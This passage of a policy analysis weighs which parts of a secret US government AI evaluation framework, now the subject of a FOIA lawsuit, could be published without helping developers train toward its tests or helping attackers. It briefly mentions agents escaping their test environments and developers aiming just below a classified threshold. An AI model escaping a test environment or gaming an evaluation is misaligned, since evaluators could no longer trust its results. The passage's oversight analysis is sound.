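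Even under a secret framework, reviewers could find a dangerous flaw and get the company to fix it before release, so Cato goes too far in concluding that a framework that raises more questions than it answers is worse than none. But outsiders can't tell whether reviewers have done this, so they can't count it as evidence for the framework.

The word "criteria" is also ambiguous. It could mean the kinds of ability that officials test, which are safe to publish, or the exact tasks, which are not. The "operational details" that the coalition requested could likewise include anything from a timetable to the location of a server.

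Protect Democracy also cites the July attack on Hugging Face, of which OpenAI and METR each published a detailed account by late August. It alleges in its complaint that independent evaluators can't know whether the government's framework tests for this kind of failure, and that this secrecy holds back safety work. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI and METR were explaining a past event, not disclosing a test they planned to use again. Still, a sentence stating whether the review covers agents that escape their test environment would give a developer little to train on.

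The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* objects that the framework, judging by the leaks, doesn't seem to address many of the main concerns about AI safety. That may be right, since the order's benchmarking process covers only cyber capabilities. But the leaks may omit important parts of the framework, so neither critics nor the government's supporters can show whether the objection is correct.

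### Which parts could help a developer or an attacker

No one has reported that the framework contains test items, answer keys or scoring code. Those belong to the classified benchmarking process, and the lawsuit does not cover them. The table lists the reported parts of the framework, what it should contain under the order, and the two classified parts for comparison.

| Part | Could a developer train towards the test with it? | Could an attacker use it? | Possible treatment |
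|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks and answers (classified) | Yes | Yes, if they involve real software flaws | Keep secret |
| Threshold for a covered model (classified) | It could aim just below the number | Hardly | Keep secret for now, but prove that it hasn't changed |
| Definition of a covered model | No, but it could change its release plans to avoid review | No | Publish |
| Steps for asking whether a model is covered | No | No | Publish |
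| Length of the review | No | Only the dates for a particular model | Publish the rule and withhold the dates until release |
| Storage, logs and employees' access | No | Yes, if the text names sites or systems | Publish the standard and withhold the details |
| Offices that take part and who decides | No | Names of individual staff could help a spy | Publish the offices |
| Criteria for choosing trusted partners | No | Hardly | Publish |
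| Names of trusted partners | No | Yes, while they have a model that others lack | Withhold until general release, then reconsider |
| Terms on confidentiality and intellectual property | No | No | Publish the standard contract |

Most of the framework would give a developer nothing to train a model on. Withholding it wouldn't prevent training on the rest, because the companies with the strongest models have already seen the text.

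A developer that knows the definition exempts open models could avoid review by releasing its model's weights. The large companies know about the exemption from the meetings, and Axios has reported it publicly. If Tarn were an American company that wasn't invited to the meetings, it would still want to see the exact wording, to know whether to leave 30 days for a review of Heron before any trusted partner gets access.

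Deciding whether to publish the threshold is harder. The order lets officials share assessments with developers, so one company might learn the threshold while its rival doesn't. Publishing it would remove that advantage but let every developer aim for it, and the public would learn little from a score on a test it can't see. Officials could instead publish a cryptographic commitment to the threshold and reveal it when they retire the benchmark, so that outsiders could check whether officials had changed it to suit a particular company.

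The two sides disagree most directly about naming the trusted partners. Protect Democracy wants to know who gets early access, because a list would be the best evidence for or against favouritism. The same list would show attackers which organisations they could break into to reach an unreleased model.

That danger shrinks once anyone can use the model. Some of the June messages may concern models that are now on general release, such as GPT-5.6, which OpenAI launched on 9 July after working with the government. The customer lists would still be commercially sensitive, but the government could ask the partners for permission to name them. It could also now publish the number of partners in each industry and let a congressional committee check the names.

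The framework's legal basis is a separate matter from testing. The government could name the laws it relies on without releasing its lawyers' advice, which it may have a good claim to withhold.

### Where the public record is too thin

Nobody outside the process can tell whether the framework is an evaluation plan. The reports describe a timetable, security rules and the people involved. They don't mention how hard testers will try to bring out a model's abilities, how they will score it, or what happens if the model does badly. The order forbids reading it as a licensing rule, so a bad result might lead to a request, a mutually agreed delay, or nothing. The framework may contain nothing like the thresholds in Heron's plan.

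It is also unclear which foreign governments, if any, can see the models. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with them. This matters to AISI, which has tested American models before their release. A rule against such sharing would remove one of the few outside checks on the results. Publishing that rule would reveal nothing about any test.

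The largest gap is in the claim of grave damage. The seven pages could include the location of a secure facility or a description of what the government fears most, and either might justify withholding a paragraph. It is harder to believe that every sentence is that sensitive, because the government has released the title and an official has discussed the framework with reporters. But outsiders can't rule it out without reading the text.

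The Freedom of Information Act lets courts examine withheld records in private and order the release of any part that no exemption covers. A judge could therefore do some of the work of a trusted reviewer by checking the government's stated reasons against the full document. That check would cover only whether the law allows the government to withhold the framework, so the public wouldn't learn from it whether the review is any good.
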